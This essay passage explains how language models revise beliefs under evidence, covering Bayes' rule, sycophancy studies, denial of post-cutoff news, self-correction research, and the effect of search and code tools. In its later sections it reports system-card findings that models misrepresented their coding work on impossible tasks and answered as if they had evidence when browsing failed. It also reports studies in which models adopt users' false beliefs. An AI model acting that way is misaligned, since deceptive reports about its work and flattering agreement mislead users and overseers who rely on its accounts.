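Bayes' rule specifies how far new evidence E should change the probability of a claim H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

Suppose a model is 75% sure that the answer to a two-option question is B. It then learns that another source, which is right 70% of the time, chose A. The source had a 30% chance of choosing A if B is right, and a 70% chance if A is right. The probability of B should therefore fall to

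(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.225 / 0.4 ≈ 56%

The model should be much less sure but keep its answer. If the source had chosen B, the probability should have risen to 87.5%. A source that is right only half the time would choose A equally often whether the correct answer was A or B, so its choice should not change the model's confidence.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Someone who follows Bayes' rule can't learn anything from their own guesses. If a coin could have any bias, all equally likely at the start, then after three heads and one tail the chance of heads on the next toss is 2/3. Imagining that toss shouldn't change the forecast for the one after it. An imagined head would raise the forecast to 5/7 and an imagined tail would lower it to 4/7, but the average, weighted by the chance of each result, is still 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3. Statisticians call this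 lack of change on average the martingale property.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested models such as Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this property by giving them a series of data, letting them continue it, and checking whether their predictions drifted. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Drift was more common when the models generated 100 more tosses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a list of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

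Drift could matter in practice. A drug company halfway through a trial might ask a model to generate results for the remaining patients, and those invented results could change the trial's conclusion about the drug. Falck and colleagues conclude that models don't learn from a prompt in a Bayesian way. But small errors add up over a long series, so these failures are a weaker guide to how a model responds to a single piece of evidence.

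*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models learn from feedback. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, who then revealed which flight they preferred. The model had to work out whether the user cared about price, duration, number of stops or departure time. For comparison, a program applied Bayes' rule to all 624 possible sets of preferences. Random choices would be right 33% of the time.

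| | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Most models learned little after the first round of feedback, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor continuing to 30 rounds helped much. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without special training often use a simple rule, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

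Training on the program's guesses worked better than training on the right answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. This may be because the guesses show what you can infer from the evidence so far, whereas nobody could work out the right answer in the first round. The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and at online shopping.

### When a document contradicts memory

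A model has no stored knowledge about a simulated traveller's tastes, but it often has some about a factual question. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had models answer questions from memory, then showed them passages supporting a different answer. Earlier researchers had swapped names in a text, which could put the Washington Monument in London, and models tended to ignore the altered text. Xie's team had ChatGPT write coherent passages instead. GPT-4 kept its original answer 9% of the time when it saw only two passages supporting the different answer, and 65% of the time when it saw one passage for each answer.

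Two equally convincing passages on opposite sides cancel out under Bayes' rule, so keeping the original answer is reasonable, although Xie and colleagues call this preference confirmation bias. The effect of passage order is harder to defend. Llama 2 7B kept its original answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 83% when that passage came last.

Whether a model should follow a document depends on which of them is right. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) covered both cases with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. Models received either the original document or a version with an altered answer.

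| | Follows a wrong document when its own answer was right | Follows a right document when its own answer was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus (2024 version) | 31% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |

The models were more likely to follow a document when they had given their own answer a low probability, and less likely when the document's answer was far from their own. When asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory but accepted the document's figure of 30 mg. It also accepted 45 mg from an altered version of the document, but went back to 20 mg when the altered figure was 12 or 300 mg. A model that checks a figure against its memory catches absurd errors but misses plausible ones, and it can also reject a figure that is surprising but true.

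*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as fact-checkers. Each model judged a claim several times without evidence, and the researchers called the model confident if it always gave the same verdict. They then supplied accurate or doctored evidence. Accurate evidence corrected 67% of the errors DeepSeek-V3 was unsure about, but only 41% of its confident ones. Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats every time, so these errors are harder to detect as well as to correct.

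When given doctored evidence, DeepSeek-V3 kept 72% of its confident, correct verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 56% and Llama 3 8B kept only 30%. Only DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more likely to be corrected by accurate evidence than misled by doctored evidence.

### Clinging to an answer and giving way

A model's own earlier answers are also part of the prompt. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of these answers in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They put 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities to Gemma 3 12B. They then told Gemma the answer and accuracy of a made-up second model, which let them choose both. In half the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

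When Gemma could see its answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although it provided no new information. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed it about as often as when its own answer was hidden. The effect therefore depended on Gemma treating the answer as its own.

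Opposing advice had too much influence. When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice reduced its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreeing advice had about the right effect. Under Bayes' rule, a model should switch answers only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. The last column shows the confidence below which Gemma switched more often than not.

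| Adviser's stated accuracy | Bayes' rule: switch below | Gemma: usually switched below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma often gave up answers it had good reason to keep, even though the 50% adviser was no better than a coin toss and the prompt included this fact.

When Gemma could see its first answer, these two biases worked against each other, and its final confidence in that answer was slightly too high on average. It switched answers 39% of the time when given opposing advice, compared with 85% when its first answer was hidden. Ordinary chats also keep earlier answers visible, so a chatbot may change its answers too rarely or too often, depending on which bias is stronger. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B had both biases. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

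### Pressure and evidence

The advice in that experiment counted as evidence because it came with a stated accuracy. "Are you sure?" is evidence only if users are more likely to ask it when an answer is wrong. Suppose a user objects to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If a model was 90% sure of its answer, an objection should reduce that to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 75%

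If another user objects to right and wrong answers equally often, the model should stay at 90%, however firmly that user insists. A model that yields to pressure will change its answer for both users. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth "sycophancy". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes 2025 research in which models moved further towards users' beliefs than Bayes' rule allows. Another team traced sycophancy to late layers that override facts the model has learned. If so, a model can change its answer while the fact it learned stays in its weights.

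Counting how often a model changes its answer combines good revisions with bad ones. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) cites SycEval, a benchmark that separates helpful corrections from reversals of right answers. To reduce these reversals, the paper has the model write down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the objection "I think you are wrong" from the alternative answer a user may offer, because earlier experiments usually combined them.

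Recent models still adopt users' mistakes. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), users stated a wrong belief along with their question. With reasoning turned on, Qwen gave the user's wrong answer to 56.1% of the questions on which it had been uncertain. For Doubao, a chatbot from ByteDance, the figure was 39.8%. Telling Qwen not to be sycophantic raised its share of correct answers by at most 7.2 percentage points. An uncertain model should give some weight to a user's belief, and it can't know that every user in the experiment is wrong. But an unsupported assertion is weak evidence, and the models often adopted it as their answer.

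### True events that look invented

Models can also reject good evidence. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy tried an early version of Google's Gemini 3 that had no internet access and no pretraining data from after 2024. It wouldn't accept that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles and images from that year, it replied that they were fabricated, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Karpathy wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". The model apologised once it could search the web, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

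In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, journalists at *Wired* asked several chatbots why this had happened. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." In *Wired*'s report, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude also first denied the event, but then searched for news and gave an accurate summary.

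It was reasonable for the models to start with a low probability, because countries rarely capture each other's presidents. Their mistake was to treat the absence of the event from their training text as evidence against it. If the capture had happened a year before the knowledge cutoff, thousands of pages would have mentioned it, so finding no trace would be strong evidence that it hadn't. But text from before the cutoff can't report a later event:

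P(no trace | it happened after the cutoff) = P(no trace | it didn't happen) = 1

Under Bayes' rule, the missing trace should then leave the probability that the event happened unchanged. When a model says that such a claim looks made up, its output reflects how far the claim is from its training text. That distance would be the same whether or not the event had happened, so the denial fails Nozick's sensitivity test.

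Judging claims this way often works, because invented stories tend to be unusual. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content and Real-World Evidence* (2026), a model correctly classified a video about an asteroid hitting the Moon as fake, partly because such an event would have been major news. But a model also called a video of a real construction accident fake because it judged the injury "highly improbable".

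Strong evidence should still overcome a low starting probability. Articles from several newspapers are far more likely to exist if an event happened than if it didn't. But in its replies to Karpathy, Gemini treated the articles as part of a trick. Someone faking an event would also produce convincing articles, so on that assumption they were no longer evidence that the event had happened. This suspicion may come from training and testing, which expose models to many invented scenarios. A model also has no clock, so unless the prompt gives the date, it can't tell how much time has passed since its training cutoff.

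Models do accept some news from after their cutoff. Sun and colleagues also tested models on 3,995 true claims about recent events, each with a supporting source. The models generally accepted information they lacked more readily than they revised confident errors. They were asked to check a claim against the evidence supplied, whereas Gemini and ChatGPT were responding to a user's surprising claims. The results could differ because of the task or because of how unlikely the claims were.

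The problem persists in 2026 models. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 could pick out invented references. Most were too quick to flag real papers published after their cutoffs as invented. Reminding a model of its cutoff reduced these false alarms, mainly because the model abstained instead, which is sensible when it can't look the paper up. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that models differ greatly in how often they refuse to answer questions about events after the cutoff, from 13% of the time for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

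A model can also give an outdated answer without any sign of doubt. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to recognise facts that had changed since the model's training cutoff, using 1,342 facts with dated histories. If only 20% of the answers could be checked, using the probe to choose them would catch 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% using an estimate of how often such facts change and 45% using uncertainty about the first token. The model's hidden states can't contain information from after the cutoff, so the probe must be detecting which facts are likely to have changed, not the changes themselves.

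## Can a model correct itself without outside evidence?

A model can also revise an answer without new evidence, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. The second attempt uses the same weights and the same question, so it adds computation but no information. That may be enough to fix a calculation error, but it can't supply a birthday that wasn't in the training data.

### Early attempts

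*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested four models, including GPT-4. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and then answered again with the review in the prompt. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, one review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options often looked relevant, and the request to find problems may have pushed the model towards them.

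Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that some of those experiments used the right answers to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions this way, but a user who already had the answers would not need the model. Other gains came from a poor first prompt. When the task was to write sentences containing a list of given words, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. A clearer first prompt scored 81.8% without correction, and self-correction then lowered that to 75.1%.

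Letting copies of a model criticise each other didn't solve the problem either. When both methods used nine responses per question, a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among separate answers scored 88.2%.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this early research, found that models could usually improve an answer when they had reliable feedback. But they couldn't produce reliable feedback on their own answers just by following a prompt, except on tasks with answers that are unusually easy to check. Training a model specifically to give feedback also worked, though it often took more than 100,000 examples.

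### How reasoning models recheck their work

Reasoning models get rewards for right final answers, and they often keep working after reaching an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what this extra work achieves. They used a language model to mark each point where a possible answer appeared in eight models' written reasoning on maths problems. Over 90% of the passages between one answer and the next ended with the same answer. For most models, under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The work after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

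These figures exclude mistakes a model caught before reaching its first answer, so they understate how much reasoning models correct themselves. But they do show that seeing a model check an answer it has reached is weak evidence that the answer is right.

Training on examples of rechecking still seems to help. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on reasoning that either stopped at the first answer or continued to the sixth. Training on the longer examples improved accuracy by about 4 points on average, but nearly all of the improvement came from better first answers.

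A model can appear to correct itself when it has only reformatted its answer. If a grading program can't read the first version but can read the second, measured accuracy rises even though the content hasn't changed. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), when DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, only five failed answers became passing ones, and in all five the model had changed only the formatting. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found the same problem in small and mid-sized models.

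### Why accurate models gain less

A second look can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows how the two effects combine:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Here a is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama 3.1 70B was right 89.3% of the time at first. Revision repaired 35.0% of its errors and spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers, yet accuracy fell:

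0.107 × 0.350 − 0.893 × 0.054 ≈ −0.011

Revision made 159 right answers wrong and 122 wrong answers right, a net loss, because so many of the first answers were already right. If the model had changed right and wrong answers at the same rates, revision would have helped only if less than about 87% of the first answers had been right.

Zhang tested 29 open models. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a set of questions about cause and effect. The largest gain on GSM8K was 25.5 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, but its first answers were only 17% accurate, which is oddly low for this model on school maths. Some of the gain may therefore have come from correcting the format of answers. More forceful instructions to reconsider made results worse on BoolQ because they spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

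Stronger models may also be worse at correcting the errors they do make. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own mistakes, apparently because the stronger models' mistakes were more fundamental.

### Noticing an error and fixing it

Noticing that an answer is wrong and knowing the right one are separate abilities. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured both on trivia questions, which leave no chain of reasoning to go back over. Gemma 3 27B went through three stages:

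1. It answered 7,227 questions, always choosing the most probable token, and stated its confidence in each answer.
2. It saw each question again with its own answer and judged whether the answer was correct.
3. It gave a second answer.

When Gemma reviewed its own answers, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It marked 98% of its right answers as correct, so it changed few of them to wrong ones, but it also marked 68% of its wrong answers as correct. It changed 27% of those, and nearly all the wrong answers it had marked as wrong. Only about a third of these changes produced a right answer, so the review corrected roughly 15% of the errors.

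The improvement needs explaining because Gemma had already given its most probable answer. Kumaran and colleagues draw a comparison with recall and recognition in people, who may fail to remember a name but still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. Once an answer is in the prompt, the model can process it together with the question. Asking again may also have helped simply because recall can depend on the prompt format.

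Token probabilities predicted Gemma's judgments of its own answers with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding its stated confidence raised this to 0.83. A probe at the line break after the answer, where Kumaran's team had earlier found the estimate behind confidence ratings, reached 0.99. To test whether the model can use that information, the team garbled the answer in the prompt, which left Gemma almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break recovered about 74% of this ability. But removing that state from an ordinary run had no effect, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

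Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, its stated confidence was close to guessing at predicting which changes would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.52. The probe reached 0.61, so the hidden states contain a weak signal of whether the model can find the right answer. The signal was stronger in Qwen2.5 7B, where the probe reached 0.77.

### When checking is easier than answering

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes only a few seconds. Reviewing its own answer should help a model most on problems like this, where it can test the answer without solving the problem again.

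In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several kinds of task. The easiest to check was SAT, a logic puzzle made up of conditions such as "A is true or B is false". The model has to make each letter true or false so that all the conditions hold. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of letters, but checking one only means going down the list. The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

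| Accuracy | SAT, first answer | SAT, second answer | Expert questions, first answer | Expert questions, second answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 35% | 65% | 10% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 94% | 11% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 93% | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% | 83% | 17% | 24% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 on SAT, 2.5 on expert questions) | 97% | 100% | 34% | 35% |

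Reviewing their answers removed about two-thirds of the models' errors on SAT and changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On the expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but made 9.3% wrong, so its accuracy barely changed. The weaker models' gains on these questions are hard to interpret. Random guessing scores 20% on five-option questions, so a model that is right only 14% of the time could improve by switching answers at random.

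In another test, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, self-correction also helped more on puzzle types whose answers were easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65 across about 23 types. Two language models rated how easy each type's answers were to check, so the correlation depends partly on their ratings.

A model can also check facts that it has learned in more than one way. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of listing politicians born in New York. A model may wrongly include someone by association, then give the correct birthplace when asked about that person alone. A model that gives the wrong year of birth might also detect that it conflicts with the year of death and the age at death. Both checks work only because the training text contained the missing information in another form. If the training text contained nothing that bears on a stranger's birthday, the best answer a model can give after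 a second look is "I don't know".

### What web search adds

Web search can give a model evidence it lacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, describes tests with and without search. Models wrote long answers about concepts and specific objects for a test called LongFact, and biographies of notable people for one called FActScore. OpenAI's o3 then listed the factual claims in each answer and looked them up online. The error rates come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

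| Share of claims that were wrong | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, no search | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o3, with search | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning, no search | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning, search | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Search removed about three-quarters of the errors in biographies, but only a quarter to a third of the errors about concepts. After pretraining, a model is most likely to invent facts that it can't work out from other facts, and biographies contain many of these, such as dates and places. GPT-5 without search made fewer errors than o3 with search, so better training can matter as much as access to the web.

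Low error rates on questions about notable people don't carry over to obscure facts. Without search, the same version of GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 40% of SimpleQA questions. According to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, it also got 39% of its citations wrong when it couldn't go online.

The best available comparison of GPT-5.2 with and without browsing is second-hand. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), an article that cites Mashable, gives an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, and a lower one with browsing. AIgazine reports that 5.8% of responses had a major error, which is probably the figure with browsing. If so, browsing roughly halved the rate.

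Other reports measure different things. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a score of 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified, Google's revision of SimpleQA, but that score doesn't show how much search would help. The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on conversations in which users had reported an error. Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

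### Running code and checking proofs

Running a program is a stricter test than consulting a web page. A web page contains someone's claim, which a model can misjudge, but the model's judgment doesn't affect whether its code crashes or returns the wrong total. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that feedback from running code helps models fix it.

A proof checker does the same for mathematics. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, so a persuasive argument with a gap fails. Baldur, a 2023 system, used a proof checker to improve the proofs a model wrote. Each rejection is also a reliable label for a mistake. Karbasi and colleagues' detector needs such labels, and true text alone can't provide them.

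Software tests and proof checkers cover only what someone has specified, and neither can verify a fact such as a person's birthday. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year would pass tests for 2023 and 2024 but give the wrong answer for 1900. A proof checker can confirm that a formal statement is true, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

A model may also misreport the checker's result to the user. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes coding tasks designed to be impossible. OpenAI classed GPT-5.2's responses as deceptive in 25.6% of them, up from 17.6% for GPT-5.1. Some of these responses were attempts to build the missing software from scratch, which OpenAI considers arguably harmless. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Users can avoid this problem by reading the checker's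 output directly.

### Errors that survive the tools

Search doesn't remove every error. On typical ChatGPT questions with browsing enabled, 4.8% of responses from GPT-5 with reasoning contained a major factual error, compared with 22.0% for o3, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. In five areas, including law, finance and news, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong, but an answer usually contains several claims. If each of seven claims has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, there is about a 5.5% chance that at least one is. In *Introducing GPT-5.2*, OpenAI still advises users to double-check anything critical.

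One cause of these errors is that the model doesn't search. If the software lets the model decide whether to search, the decision depends on the same imperfect sense of what the model knows. In the Maduro case, Claude corrected itself only after it had searched. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the trained model was most confident in the wrong answers it kept repeating, so searching only when unsure would miss many of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives hallucination rates from 22% to 94% for 26 leading models on one accuracy benchmark. Models that guess this readily may also skip searches they need, though the benchmark doesn't test that. Developers can require a search for every factual question, but this makes answers slower.

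A search can also return inaccurate information. In ClashEval, GPT-4o often abandoned a correct answer when an altered document contradicted it. A model that relies more on documents will therefore correct more of its own errors but also repeat more of the documents' errors.

Models sometimes misreport what is in the prompt as well. The AI Index describes a test of whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. When a false statement was presented as the user's own belief, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models did well when the same belief was attributed to another person, so they could evidently read the sentence, and the errors seem to come from how they respond to a user who is wrong.

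A model may even answer as if it had evidence when it has none. OpenAI gave models questions that required browsing and made the browsing tool fail. In the 2025 tests, o3 responded deceptively 61% of the time, GPT-5 with reasoning 11% and GPT-5.2 9.1%. GPT-5.2 did much worse when OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. It still answered 54% of the time when the prompt allowed a free reply, and 88.8% when the prompt set a strict format, such as a single whole number, that left no room to say the image was missing. Models have continued to improve at reporting broken search tools, which GPT-6 Astra failed to mention a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

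### Is a model with tools still limited to text?

A search tool returns mostly text, so the model still depends on what other people have observed and written down, but that text can be recent. If a company's chief executive resigned last week, a model that reads today's news will answer differently than it would have if the executive had stayed. Its answer can then pass Nozick's sensitivity test, which an answer from memory would fail. Searching may not correct a popular myth, because many pages repeat it.

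A program's output is also text, but nobody wrote it in advance. The model chooses an input, and the result depends on what the code does. A model that runs code this way is more like the four-year-olds who tried blocks on Yiu and colleagues' machine than the models that read descriptions of other people's trials. Bender and Koller accepted that tests paired with code could provide partial grounding. A thermometer connected to the model would let it check claims about the physical world in the same way, even if the reading arrived as the characters "21.4".

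A model working in text can therefore track the facts, but only if it consults a source that depends on them. For a stranger's birthday, that source is a record someone made at the time.
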